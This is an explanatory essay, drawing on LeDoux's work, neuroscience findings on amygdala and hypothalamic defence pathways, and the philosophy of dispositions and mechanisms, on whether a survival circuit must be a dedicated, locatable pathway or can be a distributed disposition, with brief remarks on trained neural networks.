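# Must a survival circuit be a locatable mechanism, or can it be a distributed disposition?

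## What a survival circuit is, and what locating one would mean

A survival circuit is a system in an animal's brain that detects a particular kind of challenge or opportunity, such as a predator or a meal, and organises behaviour and physiology to deal with it. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux introduced the concept in *Rethinking the Emotional Brain* (2012), and researchers who study responses to threat still use it. *The risks of unconcern*, a paper on the dangers of being too insensitive to threat, quotes his description of what such circuits do and treats "defensive survival circuit" as one of the established names for the brain systems that respond to threat.

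The word "circuit" suggests wiring that an anatomist could trace, but LeDoux defines a survival circuit mostly by its function, which could be carried out in many ways. In some animals, the parts that produce defensive behaviour might be scattered throughout the nervous system, each also doing other things. Would such an animal have a survival circuit, or only behave as if it had one? The same question arises for artificial neural networks, which acquire their abilities through training, without an engineer designing a defence system.

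### LeDoux's definition

LeDoux defines survival circuits as "sensory-motor integrative devices that serve specific adaptive purposes". Each responds to information about a particular kind of challenge or opportunity and controls the behaviour and bodily adjustments that help resolve the situation. He lists at least five: defence, energy and nutrition, fluid balance, thermoregulation (keeping body temperature in range) and reproduction. He leaves out a circuit for anger because he classes aggression by the purpose it serves. An animal that attacks to protect itself uses defence circuitry, one that fights over a mate uses reproductive circuitry, and a predator killing its prey uses feeding circuitry.

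Activating such a circuit does more than trigger a reflex. The brain prioritizes some responses and inhibits other activities, brain and body become aroused, attention turns to whatever is relevant, motivation changes, and the animal learns. The standard laboratory case is a rat that has heard a tone while receiving a mild electric shock. When the tone later sounds alone, the rat freezes, and its heart rate, blood pressure and stress hormones change. The tone also suppresses eating and makes the rat press a bar for food less often, and rats will learn a new action to turn the tone off. LeDoux calls this overall condition a global organismic state, a body-wide state in which the brain's resources temporarily serve one purpose.

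LeDoux identifies survival circuits by their function, not by the movements they produce. Most mammals flee on four legs, humans on two, bats by flying and whales by swimming, but he holds that the core circuitry is largely the same, with different motor outputs. He also thinks a single unified defence circuit is unlikely. In rodents, different subdivisions of the same brain structures process threats from predators and threats from members of their own species. So even on the most anatomical reading of the term, someone looking for the defence circuit should expect to find several.

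### Circuits without feelings

LeDoux coined the term "survival circuit" largely to avoid the word "fear". In *Coming to terms with fear* (2014), he wrote that he and others had made a mistake in calling the brain's threat-detecting system the "fear system", because most people assume that a fear system's job is to produce feelings of fear. In *As soon as there was life, there was danger* (2022), he describes how the amygdala, the deep brain structure at the centre of his rat research, became a "fear centre" in novels, songs and self-help books, and how lecture hosts often introduced him as the man who had discovered how the amygdala produces conscious fear.

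The evidence for separating survival circuits from feelings comes mostly from people, who can report what they feel. Damage to the amygdala disrupts threat conditioning (learning, as the rat does, that a neutral signal predicts harm) but leaves people able to remember the training. Damage to the hippocampus, which conscious memory of events depends on, has the opposite effect. Healthy people show bodily responses to threats that appear too briefly for them to notice, and they report no particular feeling. One woman with damage to the amygdala on both sides of her brain could still feel afraid. LeDoux concludes that a threat sets off two processes, one that runs through the amygdala and controls behaviour and physiology, and another in the cortex that assembles the experience of fear. Survival circuits supply some of the material for that experience but do not produce it. LeDoux and Brown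 (2017), in *A higher-order theory of emotional consciousness*, contrast their account of feelings with the traditional view that evolution programmed feelings into areas below the cortex. *Using Neuroscience to Help Understand Fear and Anxiety* recommends reserving "fear" for the feeling and calling the brain systems that respond to threats defensive circuits.

Separating survival circuits from feelings makes the question of location easier to handle, because one can ask whether an animal or a machine has a survival circuit without first settling whether it feels anything. LeDoux doubts that science can settle that second question for animals.

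### A creature that reliably avoids harm

Suppose a small creature, real or simulated, leaves hot ground, retreats from predators and avoids places where it has been harmed. Observers test it a thousand times and it never fails. What else must be true inside it for it to have a survival circuit?

Very different internal organizations could produce this record. A single threat detector might receive signals from every sense and drive every escape movement. There might instead be a hundred separate reflexes, one per hazard, with nothing in common except their effect. Or every cell might contribute a little to escape and a little to feeding, navigation and everything else the creature does. Harm might even play no part in producing the behavior. A creature that merely moves towards light would do very well in a world where all the hazards are in the dark, but it would not avoid a hazard placed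 in the light.

Bacteria retreat from harmful chemicals and move towards nutrients, although each is a single cell with no neurons. Every organism has to manage energy and fluids, defend itself and reproduce. LeDoux distinguishes these requirements from survival circuits, the neural means by which each animal species meets them. By this definition, a bacterium performs survival functions, which don't require neurons, but has no survival circuit. Flies do have survival circuits, since researchers have identified circuits that control freezing in them, although flies have no amygdala.

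LeDoux does not insist on any particular anatomy, but reliable avoidance of harm is not enough for him, and something neural has to implement it. His definition leaves open how neatly delimited that implementation must be, and his practice gives only a partial hint. He recalls that early research on emotion concentrated on what individual brain areas do, as if functions were literally located in them, and that he wanted instead to map the flow of information from sensory receptors to motor outputs. Such a route is less localized than a single area, since it passes through many regions and other signals could use parts of it.

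### Dispositions and the mechanisms behind them

The thousand tests measure what philosophers call a disposition, a readiness to do a certain thing in certain circumstances. The stock example is fragility, the disposition of a glass to shatter when struck. Striking is the stimulus condition and shattering is the manifestation. A glass that is never struck is still fragile, because the disposition concerns what would happen if it were.

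The obvious analysis of dispositions, that an object has the disposition to do M in circumstances C if and only if it would do M were C to occur, faces standard counterexamples, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) sets out. Two of them carry over to defence. In the first, a fragile glass inside good packing material would not break if struck, because the packing masks its disposition. In the second, David Lewis imagined a styrofoam dish that is not fragile but makes a distinctive sound when struck, and a man within earshot who hates styrofoam and tears the dish apart whenever he hears that sound. The dish would break if struck, but this only mimics fragility. Like the packed glass, a rat in a small box freezes where it might otherwise run, and it would be odd to say that the walls have removed its readiness to flee. The light-following creature is closer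 to the styrofoam dish, since it gets the right outcome for a reason that has nothing to do with harm. Even the purely behavioural claim that something has a defensive disposition therefore requires, beyond a good record, some confidence about what would happen in conditions that nobody has tried.

A disposition can also be distinguished from whatever underlies it. The glass shatters because of something in its microstructure, which philosophers call the disposition's causal basis. Different fragile objects can have different bases. Some are fragile because of an irregular atomic structure, others because of weak bonds between molecules. Elizabeth Prior, Robert Pargetter and Frank Jackson took this as a reason to deny that fragility is identical with any of its bases, while David Armstrong identified the two. This report doesn't need to settle that dispute. Prior and her colleagues also argued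 that in a deterministic world every disposition must have some causal basis. If it is settled in advance that the glass breaks when struck, then something about the glass, together with the blow, must be enough to break it. The only serious exceptions that philosophers discuss are the properties of fundamental particles, such as electric charge. Something inside a reliably defensive creature therefore accounts for its defensiveness, and nobody in this debate needs to deny that. They can still disagree about whether it has to be compact, specialised or otherwise neat to count as a circuit.

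The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a minimal definition on which many philosophers now agree, that a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose activities and interactions, organised in a certain way, are responsible for that phenomenon. A mechanism therefore has to include parts and what they do. Explaining an animal's escapes by its defensive disposition only redescribes them, just as explaining that a powder causes hallucinations by its "hallucinogenic virtue" only redescribes the effect. The parts don't have to be in one place, because "Mechanisms are not necessarily localized". The entry treats localisation as a useful assumption for starting a search, which scientists sometimes have to abandon.

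A distributed disposition is easily confused with a distributed mechanism. A distributed disposition is a reliable tendency of the whole system to respond defensively to threats. Attributing one to a system is a claim about how it behaves under many conditions, not about which parts produce the behaviour. A distributed mechanism is a set of interacting parts, spread widely and perhaps shared with other jobs, that together cause the response. Saying that a system has such a mechanism is a causal claim about its internal workings, which could be false even if the behaviour is exactly as described.

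Psychologists considered a version of this question before anyone could observe the circuits. In LeDoux's account, the behaviourist B. F. Skinner treated fear as a behavioural disposition produced by a history of aversive experience. Edward Tolman treated it as an "intervening variable", a description of the relation between observable threats and observable responses, not a thing inside the animal. Clark Hull then turned intervening variables into physiological states. LeDoux himself gives neural circuits the role of Tolman's variable, writing that "the circuit function is the intervening variable."

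### Four things "locatable" can mean

When people disagree about whether a mechanism must be locatable, they may have any of four requirements in mind:

- It is confined to one place. The parts that produce the defensive response sit together, and one could draw a boundary round them.
- It is dedicated to one job. The parts mainly serve defence, wherever they happen to be.
- It is separable by intervention. An experimenter who changes or removes certain parts alters defence and leaves other functions more or less as they were.
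- It is describable by a few internal variables. A small number of quantities suffices to predict the defensive response, even if each quantity is an average over a vast number of parts.

In real systems, being in one place and having a single job do not always go together. Parts of the amygdala respond to cues for both food and threat. Recordings from individual neurons in monkeys, however, show distinct populations of cells for the two kinds of signal within the same area. A brain scanner is far too coarse to distinguish these cells, so it would show one region active in both cases. Whether the mechanism counts as dedicated thus depends on how finely we divide it, and finding that a region is not dedicated does not show that the cells inside it aren't. Conversely, the route by which a rat responds to a predator's smell is spread from the nose through the amygdala and hypothalamus to the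 brainstem, although parts of it may do little besides defence.

The most demanding literature concerns separability. The philosopher James Woodward holds that it must be possible to intervene on one cause in a mechanism without disturbing the relations among the others. Herbert Simon's looser idea, near-decomposability, requires only that the parts of a component interact more strongly with each other than with anything outside it. He supported it with a parable about two watchmakers whose customers keep interrupting them. The one who builds watches from stable sub-assemblies loses little work at each interruption and finishes more watches. Simon inferred that evolution would also tend to produce systems with separable parts. This is a reason to expect fairly separable survival circuits in animals, but a weaker reason to expect them in artificial networks, where training adjusts all the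 parts at once. In both cases separability is expected rather than required, because the minimal definition of a mechanism does not include Woodward's condition.

Some parts of the defensive response look hard to separate from other brain functions, even in animals. When a rat detects a threat, neurons release norepinephrine, dopamine and other signalling chemicals over wide areas of its brain. These chemicals also help regulate sleep, waking and attention, so blocking them would very probably disturb much more than defence.

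The requirement of a few variables is the oddest of the four, because a system can satisfy it while failing the others badly. A balloon expands when heated because the mean kinetic energy of the gas molecules rises, so they push harder on the skin. That one variable explains the expansion, but it doesn't belong to any single molecule, no group of molecules specialises in it, and nobody could remove it by taking out a part, although heating the gas raises it. If a defensive state were like that, an experimenter might measure it and turn it up or down without being able to locate it in any particular part. The creature with a hundred separate reflexes is the opposite case. Each reflex could have its own place and job, and a surgeon could cut any one of them and spare the rest, but no small set of variables would summarise the creature's defences, because the reflexes have no state in common.

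### What a trained neural network consists of

An artificial neural network is a large calculation built from simple units called artificial neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function to produce a number called its activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the output of the layers before it. Language models also contain attention heads, which move information from one position in a text to another. Training adjusts the weights, often billions of them, until the network performs well, and nobody assigns jobs to individual neurons. An experimenter can read every weight and activation exactly and change any of them, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. Working out what these numbers represent together is much harder, partly because a variable of interest may correspond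 to a pattern across many neurons, called a direction, rather than to any single neuron.

The word "survival" may not suit machines. *The Computational Primitives of Adaptation* (2026) argues that what carries over from organisms to machines is persistence, a more abstract notion, and that many artificial systems regulate variables and execute predefined responses without meeting the paper's definition of it. On this view, a network could contain a working mechanism for responding to threats and still have nothing at stake in them. Whether that mechanism should be called a "survival" mechanism is a separate question from whether anyone can locate it, and the four requirements apply to the second question either way.

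### Three possible answers

Nobody seems to have written a paper on exactly this question. The three relevant views come from debates about whether emotions have their own brain circuits, what counts as a scientific explanation, and how to explain the behaviour of trained networks. Few people in those debates would say they hold a position on survival circuits in general.

One view requires a survival circuit to be a dedicated pathway, meaning an identifiable set of parts and connections whose main job is one survival function. The pathway must normally be separable too, but it need not be in one place. Another view accepts a distributed disposition and requires none of these features, as long as the defensive organisation is reliable across a wide enough range of threats. An intermediate view requires a mechanism that experimenters could in principle manipulate, but allows it to be distributed.

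The three views disagree about some of the imagined creatures. If every cell contributes a little to escape and a little to everything else, the creature has no survival circuit on the view that requires a dedicated pathway, but it can have one on the other two. The creature with a hundred reflexes has many dedicated pathways, and is a problem mainly for those who think a survival circuit must tie its responses together through some common state. All three views, including the one that considers only dispositions, should deny that the light-following creature has a survival circuit, because it would walk straight into a lit hazard.

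## The view that a survival circuit must be a dedicated pathway

The view that a survival circuit must be a dedicated pathway is based on a real example, the rat that freezes at a tone that once came with a shock. Neuroscientists know which cell groups carry the signal, in what order they act, and what the animal loses when an experimenter interrupts the signal at a given point. People who hold this view expect other survival circuits to look similar. LeDoux did much of the work on the example and supplies most of the arguments, although he does not endorse the strict version of the view.

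### From a tone to freezing

The sound travels from the ear to the auditory thalamus, a relay deep in the brain. From there it reaches the lateral nucleus of the amygdala by two branches, a direct one and a longer one through the auditory cortex. *Emotion Circuits in the Brain* (LeDoux, 2000) reviewed evidence that either branch is enough for a rat to learn about a simple tone.

Some cells in the lateral nucleus respond to both the tone and the shock. When the two signals arrive together, the connections that carry the tone grow stronger, so a tone that barely affected these cells before training now excites them strongly. These cells excite the amygdala's central nucleus, both directly and through neighbouring nuclei. The direct connection seems to be enough, since rats with damage to the nuclei in between still learn to freeze at the tone.

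The central nucleus sends fibres to several lower brain regions, each of which handles a different part of the response. For freezing, the important region is the periaqueductal gray, a column of tissue in the midbrain. Its ventrolateral part (towards the belly and the side) acts on the motor areas that hold the animal still.

Even this well-studied pathway has more than one input. Rats also freeze when they return to the cage where they received the shocks, even if no tone sounds. The hippocampus then supplies information about the place, which enters the amygdala through the basal nuclei and reaches the same central nucleus.

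### The smell of a cat

Rodents defend themselves against the smell of a predator without any training, and the signal takes a different route. It starts in the vomeronasal organ, a second organ of smell at the base of the nasal septum, and passes to the medial amygdala. It then goes to the ventromedial hypothalamus, the premammillary nucleus (also in the hypothalamus), and finally the dorsal (upper) part of the periaqueductal gray.

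The two routes therefore end in different parts of the same midbrain structure. Silva, Gross and Gräff (2016), in *The neural circuits of innate fear*, associate the dorsal part with active defence, in which the animal escapes, or freezes with tense muscles and a racing heart. They associate the ventral part with passive freezing, in which the heart slows.

Aggressive members of the same species activate another set of hypothalamic cells, close to those that respond to predators. Silencing the predator cells weakens a mouse's responses to predators but leaves its responses to an aggressive mouse unchanged. Silencing the aggressor cells weakens its responses to aggressors. Silva and colleagues treat this as a double dissociation, the pattern researchers use to show that two systems are separate and that one is not simply easier to disrupt. It is good evidence for dedicated pathways, even within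 what an anatomist might have seen as one small region.

### Mapping the routes

Establishing the order of steps in the tone pathway required more than one method. LeDoux began with pathway tracing, in which the experimenter injects a substance that neurons take up and carry along their fibres, and later looks for where it has collected. Tracing shows that two regions are connected, but not what the animal uses the connection for.

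Lesion studies fill part of that gap. Damage to the central nucleus interferes with the learned responses generally, while damage further along the pathway impairs them separately. Damage to the lateral hypothalamus impairs a rat's blood pressure response to the tone but not its freezing, and damage to the periaqueductal gray impairs freezing but not the blood pressure response. Damage to the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis spares both but disrupts the release of stress hormones. One would expect these results from a pathway that divides into branches, and they would be hard to explain if every part contributed a little to every response.

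Recordings from neurons show that some cells in the lateral nucleus respond within 10 to 15 milliseconds of the tone's onset, earlier than cells in the central nucleus. Their responses change after one to three pairings of tone and shock, whereas responses in the auditory cortex change more slowly. LeDoux inferred that the direct branch from the thalamus drives the initial learning.

In 1997 Simon Killcross and colleagues challenged this order, arguing that signals could reach the central nucleus without passing through the lateral nucleus. LeDoux replied that their task involved hundreds of training trials, compared with tens in the studies that implicated the lateral nucleus, so the animals may have learned in a way the brain does not normally use. This is a reasonable answer, but if it is right, the main route after tens of trials need not be the only possible route after several hundred.

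The best recent evidence comes from Massi, Hagihara and colleagues (2023), in *Disynaptic specificity of serial information flow for conditioned fear*. They wrote that direct evidence for the chain from amygdala to midbrain was still scant and controversial. Using viruses that spread backwards across the connections between neurons, they identified cells in the basolateral amygdala (which includes the lateral nucleus) whose signals reach the periaqueductal gray in exactly two steps, by way of the central nucleus. They made these cells sensitive to light and switched them off while mice learned that a tone predicted a shock. The mice froze normally during training but far less at the tone the next day. In other mice, the researchers switched off basolateral cells that project to the central nucleus, regardless of where the signal went next, and found no effect on freezing on either day.

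The second result is puzzling because the larger group should include at least some of the cells in the chain. Massi and colleagues suggest that it also includes cells with opposing functions, so the effects of silencing them all cancel out. The groups of mice were small, with seven in the first and ten in the second. But if the explanation is right, an experimenter who defines a group of cells by region and immediate target can miss a function that would show up if the group were defined by the whole route.

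LeDoux contrasts following the flow of information with assigning functions to areas. The contrast matters in practice because saying that the amygdala "does fear" doesn't specify which of its roughly twelve regions matter, what they receive or where they send their signals. When Big Think asked him about the amygdala's role in learning, LeDoux answered, "What it does is a function of what connections it has." He credits his doctoral research on split-brain patients, whose two hemispheres surgeons had largely disconnected, with teaching him to think about flow. His model was Eric Kandel's work on invertebrates, which had already traced behaviour from sensory input to motor output.

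A dedicated pathway in this sense is a route through the brain and doesn't need a centre. Other routes can run through every region it crosses, as long as its own parts mainly serve one function.

### Why require a pathway at all?

One argument for this view is that a survival circuit must detect what it responds to. LeDoux says that a key component of a survival circuit is "a mechanism for computing circuit-specific stimulus information". A defence circuit has to respond to predators, hostile members of the same species and other sources of harm, but not to a mate or a meal. The computation can be crude, as when a rat recognises a cat from particular chemicals in its odour without perceiving the whole animal. But some component has to distinguish threats from everything else, and a creature without one, like the one that merely moves towards light, avoids harm without detecting it.

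The predator route contains a good candidate for this sorting stage. *Olfactory instruction for fear*, a 2015 review, reports that a compound from carnivore urine, the odour of cat fur and a secretion from stoats each act on a different detection system in the nose, but all three activate the same parts of the medial amygdala and ventromedial hypothalamus. The common feature of these odours is the danger they signal, so the convergence looks like evaluation of a threat and not just the processing of a smell.

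The argument from evaluation shows that a survival circuit needs a detector whose output drives the defensive response, but not that the detector's parts do nothing else. The same cells could signal food with one pattern of activity and threat with another, and a mechanism that read those patterns could still produce the right response. Animals may in fact use dedicated detectors, and the double dissociation in the hypothalamus suggests that they often do.

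A second argument is that a disposition doesn't explain behaviour. Saying that the rat tends to freeze at signals of danger only redescribes what it does, as Tolman's intervening variables did. Identifying the pathway lets us make predictions that the behaviour alone wouldn't support, for instance that damage at one point will remove the freezing and spare the blood pressure response. LeDoux argues that once researchers know how the amygdala's circuits store the association between tone and shock, they don't need to add a state of conscious fear to explain the learned response.

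This is a strong argument against stopping at a disposition, but it gives less support to dedication. A set of parts that also served feeding and navigation would explain the freezing just as well, if someone could say what the parts do. It is also unclear how much a pathway explains by itself. In *Causal Concepts in Biology*, the philosopher Lauren Ross objects to treating every causal concept in biology as a kind of mechanism. She points out that scientists often distinguish pathways from mechanisms, saying that different mechanisms can realise the same pathway and that one can discover a pathway without knowing its underlying mechanisms. Glennan (2025), in *On Mechanisms, Pathways, and their Models*, responds to her from within the tradition she criticises.

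The tone pathway fits Ross's description well. In *Fear conditioning and the basolateral amygdala*, Sun, Gooch and Sah (2020) conclude that strong evidence links changes in amygdala connections to fear learning, but that no known mechanism fully explains those changes. Researchers knew the route long before they could explain everything that happens along it. Naming a pathway therefore explains more than naming a tendency, because it identifies which parts matter and in what order, but it leaves much of how those parts work unexplained.

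The third argument is that biologists need parts to compare before they can claim that two animals have the same survival circuit. A bacterium and a rat both retreat from harm, but this similarity doesn't show whether they inherited the ability from a common ancestor or acquired it separately. LeDoux relies on such parts when he attributes the escapes of running and swimming mammals to the same core circuitry. The amygdala nuclei that respond to conditioned threats in rats appear to work similarly in rabbits and monkeys. According to *The proto-cortical amygdala*, a 2026 paper, reptiles, birds and amphibians have similar subdivisions of the amygdala. Even lampreys, jawless fish from one of the oldest surviving vertebrate lineages, have a forebrain strikingly like that of other vertebrates, which LeDoux takes as a hint that early vertebrates may already have had a counterpart of the amygdala.

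The comparison needs identifiable parts, but those parts can have more than one job. Biologists can recognise the amygdala in a lizard whether or not its cells also help with feeding. LeDoux also doesn't require shared ancestry for a survival circuit, since he grants such circuits to flies, whose nervous systems have no amygdala. He suggests that the nervous systems of flies and mammals may be organised on similar principles at the level of small groups of neurons, even where the larger structures have no common origin. We can therefore use the evolutionary argument to decide when two animals have the same circuit, but not what an animal must have to possess a circuit at all.

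### Several defence circuits, and an amygdala that also serves feeding

LeDoux concedes that there is probably no single, unified defence circuit. Defenders of the view can accept this and say that a rat has several dedicated pathways, one for each main kind of threat, but then they need a way to count the pathways. In *Hypothalamic representation of the imminence of predator threat* (2024), mice smelled fresh and old cat saliva. Fresh saliva, which signals a more immediate danger, activated a largely different population of cells in the ventromedial hypothalamus. The two populations could be two circuits, or one circuit that registers how close the danger is. The second description seems better because the receptors, region and threat are the same, but the wiring alone isn't enough to establish this. The populations form one circuit because both serve defence against predators, so drawing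 the circuit's boundary requires appealing to its function.

The neural route to fear varies even among predator odours. Rats with damage to the premammillary nucleus show much less fear of cat odour, but *Olfactory systems and neural circuits that modulate predator odor fear*, a 2014 review, notes that some other predator odours produce fear without that nucleus. For fox odour, *Behavioral and neurobiological implications of kairomones for rodents* (2025) lists the roles of both the premammillary nucleus and the periaqueductal gray as open questions.

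The other concession is that the amygdala also serves feeding. Its basolateral part relays learned food cues to the lateral hypothalamus, and a strong enough cue can make a rat eat when it is already full. A tone that predicts shock suppresses eating through the central nucleus. It is hard to call a region a defence mechanism when it encourages and suppresses eating as well as organising freezing.

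LeDoux replies that a region is the wrong unit. The monkey recordings mentioned earlier, which found separate cells for food and threat, support him, as does molecular imaging of individual cells, which reveals differences that don't show up at the scale of whole areas. He makes the same point against the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who argued from brain scans that different emotions activate similar areas and so probably have no circuits of their own. But he agrees with her that there is only weak evidence of dedicated circuits for the basic emotions as psychologists usually list them, which is one reason he prefers to classify circuits by survival function.

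The reply is a good one, and the experiment by Massi and colleagues further supports it, since the chain they isolated lies among cells that behave quite differently. But the reply is an empirical claim that could fail in a particular case. Defence against aggressive members of the same species is a harder case, because the part of the hypothalamus involved is also active during sex and attack. Largely separate cells there seem to control mounting and attack, but according to Silva and colleagues, nobody has yet worked out how either group relates to the cells for defence. If the same cells turned out to serve all three, this pathway would not count as dedicated, even though it plainly produces defence.

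Mills, Lee and colleagues (2026) question both the sharing of regions and the completeness of the map in *Amygdalostriatal transition zone neurons encode sustained cue responses to guide defensive behaviors*. Amygdala cells typically respond to a threatening tone for less than a second, yet the animal may keep defending itself for as long as the tone lasts. In a small strip of tissue beside the amygdala, which the standard model leaves out, they found cells that responded throughout a 20-second tone. Stimulating this strip made mice freeze, and silencing one class of its cells impaired the learned response to the tone. The strip receives signals from the lateral amygdala but sends its own to the basal ganglia, structures that help select actions, so it looks like an additional branch.

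As a population, cells in the strip responded to cues for both reward and shock. But among the class that matters for freezing, only 2.4 per cent responded in the same direction to both cues, while 38 per cent either responded to just one or rose for one and fell for the other. This counts against the idea that the cells merely signal that something important is happening. It doesn't quite show the separate populations LeDoux described, because a cell whose activity rises for shock and falls for reward carries information about both.

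The tone and predator routes also cross. Impairing hypothalamic cells in the predator route reduces learned fear of a tone, and *Auditory fear memory retrieval requires BLA-LS and LS-VMH circuitries* (2025) traces a connection from the basolateral amygdala through the septum to the same hypothalamic nucleus. The dorsal periaqueductal gray is at the end of one pathway but also near the beginning of another, because it appears to help carry information about pain up to the amygdala. *Periaqueductal gray activates antipredatory neural responses in the amygdala of foraging rats* (2024) describes how electrically stimulating the dorsal periaqueductal gray can replace the shock in training.

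Chemical signals that serve many functions complicate matters further. Gu, Piper and colleagues (2019), in *A brainstem-central amygdala circuit underlies defensive responses to learned threats*, studied the locus coeruleus, a small brainstem nucleus that supplies norepinephrine to much of the brain. Inhibiting its nerve endings in the central amygdala made rats freeze less at a learned tone, and activating them made the rats freeze more. The locus coeruleus is not dedicated to defence, but the experimenters could act on its signal at the one place where it meets the pathway. This gives some support to the idea that the defensive function can be separated from the others, though measuring freezing cannot show that the rats' other functions were spared.

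A defender of dedicated pathways can reasonably treat the chain from thalamus to midbrain as the core of the circuit and the locus coeruleus as an outside influence. Excluding the strip beside the amygdala from the core is harder, since learned freezing depends on that strip. The phrase "main job" in the definition of a dedicated pathway allows some sharing without specifying how much, so two anatomists who agreed on every connection could still disagree about where the defence circuit ends.

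## The view that reliable defensive organisation is enough

The two anatomists could stop looking for a boundary and ask whether the animal reliably detects threats and protects itself from them. Some people would say that an animal with this distributed disposition has a defensive survival circuit, and that its anatomy only shows how it comes to have one. The neuroscientists whose work best supports this view do not hold it, so anyone defending it has to rely on arguments they made for other purposes.

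### Defining a circuit by what it is for

The first argument comes from LeDoux, who defines survival circuits by function rather than by movements. He argues that this definition gives researchers "a species-independent set of criteria" for identifying brain systems that detect significant events and control responses to them. Researchers can then apply these criteria to invertebrates, which face the same problems as vertebrates but have nervous systems that differ from theirs and from one another's.

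Most of the similarities LeDoux finds across these groups lie outside the large-scale wiring. The sea slug *Aplysia* has no amygdala, but it learns about threats using many of the same signalling molecules as the mammalian amygdala. LeDoux's later history of survival behaviour also covers jellyfish and hydra, which show simple forms of learning despite having diffuse, barely centralised nervous systems. Even single-celled protozoa avoid harmful stimuli and learn a little about significant ones.

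If anatomy can vary without limit among creatures that defend themselves, one might conclude that they share a functional profile, meaning the threats they respond to and the protection their responses give. Any creature with that profile would then count as having a survival circuit, no matter how its parts are arranged or how widely they are spread.

The neuroscientist Ralph Adolphs takes a similar view in *Viewpoints* (2019), an exchange among six researchers that Mobbs led for *Nature Neuroscience*. Unlike LeDoux, Adolphs uses "fear" for a functional state that an animal can be in whether or not it feels anything. He defines that state by what makes it useful for coping with threats, and thinks this can be done only by observing behaviour in a natural environment. He expects that "fear in an octopus will have very different neural details" from fear in a human or a rat.

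But variation between species shows only that no particular pathway is necessary, and leaves open whether an animal needs some dedicated pathway or other. Pendulum clocks and quartz watches have no parts in common, yet each has a steady oscillator dedicated to keeping time. Every defensive animal might similarly have a dedicated pathway, though a different one in each lineage. LeDoux holds roughly this view, since he says that invertebrates too have "specific circuits" for survival functions. Adolphs also thinks that subtypes of fear have relatively dedicated circuits below the cortex. A defender of the dispositional view therefore needs evidence that defence can lack fixed, dedicated parts even within a single animal.

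### Flexible reflexes and interchangeable parts

Lisa Feldman Barrett, whose inference from brain scans LeDoux rejected, and the neuroscientist Barbara Finlay make an argument of this kind in *Concepts, goals and the control of survival-related behaviors* (2018). The paper was written for a journal issue on survival circuits that LeDoux co-edited. Barrett and Finlay call their proposals "friendly amendments", but one would remove the assumption that a dedicated circuit triggers each defensive behaviour.

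Barrett and Finlay begin with animals in the wild. For a sparrow or a mouse, fleeing uses energy and competes with feeding, mating and caring for young. Whether it flees, and how, depends on the kind of predator, the size of its own group, alarm calls, its parasites, whether it is pregnant, the temperature and even how much grass is on the ground. They argue that the most basic "reflexes", such as the escape of newly hatched zebrafish, vary in this way too.

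Standard laboratory experiments remove most of this variation. A rat in a featureless box has no companions to warn it and nowhere to hide, and it receives a shock it can do nothing about. Barrett and Finlay conclude that defensive behaviour therefore looks more immediate and more stereotyped than it would outside the box, and that researchers then match these artificially uniform responses to neural circuits. The evidence for the tone pathway came largely from experiments like these.

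Their second argument concerns how brains control movement. An animal running from one point to another can take many trajectories. It can follow each trajectory with different combinations of hip, knee and ankle movements, and produce each joint movement with different combinations of muscle fibres. The nervous system has to choose among these to suit the slope, the hardness of the ground and how tired the muscles are, so a stored programme for running would often fail. Barrett and Finlay say that neural populations from the cortex to the spinal cord assemble each action as the animal needs it.

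Biologists use the term degeneracy for the ability of structurally different parts to perform the same function. If defence is degenerate, a mouse could use different neurons to flee an owl on different days. Barrett and Finlay suggest that more than one neural assembly can support each defensive action, and that these assemblies include neurons in the cortex and cerebellum as well as in the amygdala and midbrain. In Mobbs's exchange, Barrett adds that several assemblies might be available for the same behaviour even in the same situation.

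A defender of this view needs evidence that no fixed set of parts produces an animal's escapes. The constant element would then be that threats lead to protective action. In Mobbs, Barrett similarly defines an instance of fear by the goal it serves in a situation, such as protection, and not by any particular stimulus or movement. She points out that people sometimes laugh or fall asleep in the face of a threat, so a definition that required freezing or fleeing would miss some instances.

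The argument holds only if defensive actions are like other purposeful actions, a condition Barrett and Finlay state openly. Michael Fanselow, another participant in Mobbs's exchange, gives a reason to doubt that they are. An animal looking for food can experiment, since missing one meal won't kill it, but an animal facing a predator has no time for trial and error. Fanselow therefore expects evolution to have programmed the animal's reactions to predators. In his account, a rat's behaviour is fairly flexible when a shock is very weak and becomes less so as the shock gets stronger, and he takes the loss of flexibility as a sign that the defence system has taken over.

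Flexible movement is also compatible with a dedicated detector. A small group of cells could register that a predator is near, and the motor system could then produce the escape in any of thousands of ways. Silencing one group of cells in mice weakened defence against predators but not against aggressive mice, so these cells look like part of such a detector. The evidence for degeneracy is much stronger for how an animal runs than for how it decides that there is a threat.

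Barrett and Finlay deny that defensive behaviours have dedicated circuits, but they don't define a survival circuit as a disposition. They propose that neural populations organised in a hierarchy produce the behaviour, which is much closer to a distributed mechanism. They also treat the survival circuits that researchers usually list as a small part of a larger system for controlling action. The dispositional view accepts their denial of dedicated circuits but leaves out most of what they propose instead.

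### Defence as the work of a whole brain

Some neuroscientists suspect that known defence circuits look tidy partly because of the methods used to find them. In *Embracing Complexity in Defensive Networks*, Headley, Kanta and colleagues (2019) discuss optogenetics, the technique of controlling neurons with light that Massi and colleagues used. They accept the technique but argue that researchers mostly apply it to one circuit or cell type at a time, which encourages an "atomistic" picture of defence and makes it harder to understand how the whole nervous system responds to a threat. They recommend observing natural behaviour, recording from several sites at once, and using light to alter specific patterns of activity.

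Denis Paré, one of the four researchers, had already made a related criticism of the behavioural side. In *When scientific paradigms lead to tunnel vision* (2017), Paré and Quirk argue that nobody had directly tested the model of the amygdala as a generator of defensive behaviour, partly because researchers relied so heavily on the tone-and-shock task. They write that when researchers recorded from rats facing a more natural threat, amygdala activity did not correlate with threats.

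Both papers support holism about defence, but neither supports considering only behaviour. Headley and colleagues want subtler interventions in the brain, which would be unnecessary if the behavioural profile were all that mattered. Their criticism does weaken the case for dedicated pathways, because manipulating a single cell type reveals that cell type's contribution but little about anything it works with.

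The neuroscientist Luiz Pessoa has gone furthest in treating the brain as one integrated system. *A Network Model of the Emotional Brain* (Pessoa, 2017) cites an analysis of macaque cortex in which a core of 17 regions across three lobes had 92 per cent of all possible connections among them. Regions also work together without strong direct links. Adults who lack the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the hemispheres, show patterns of coordinated activity at rest similar to other people's. When experimenters chemically inactivated the amygdala in macaques, activity in several frontal and temporal areas became less coordinated, although the drug had not reached those areas.

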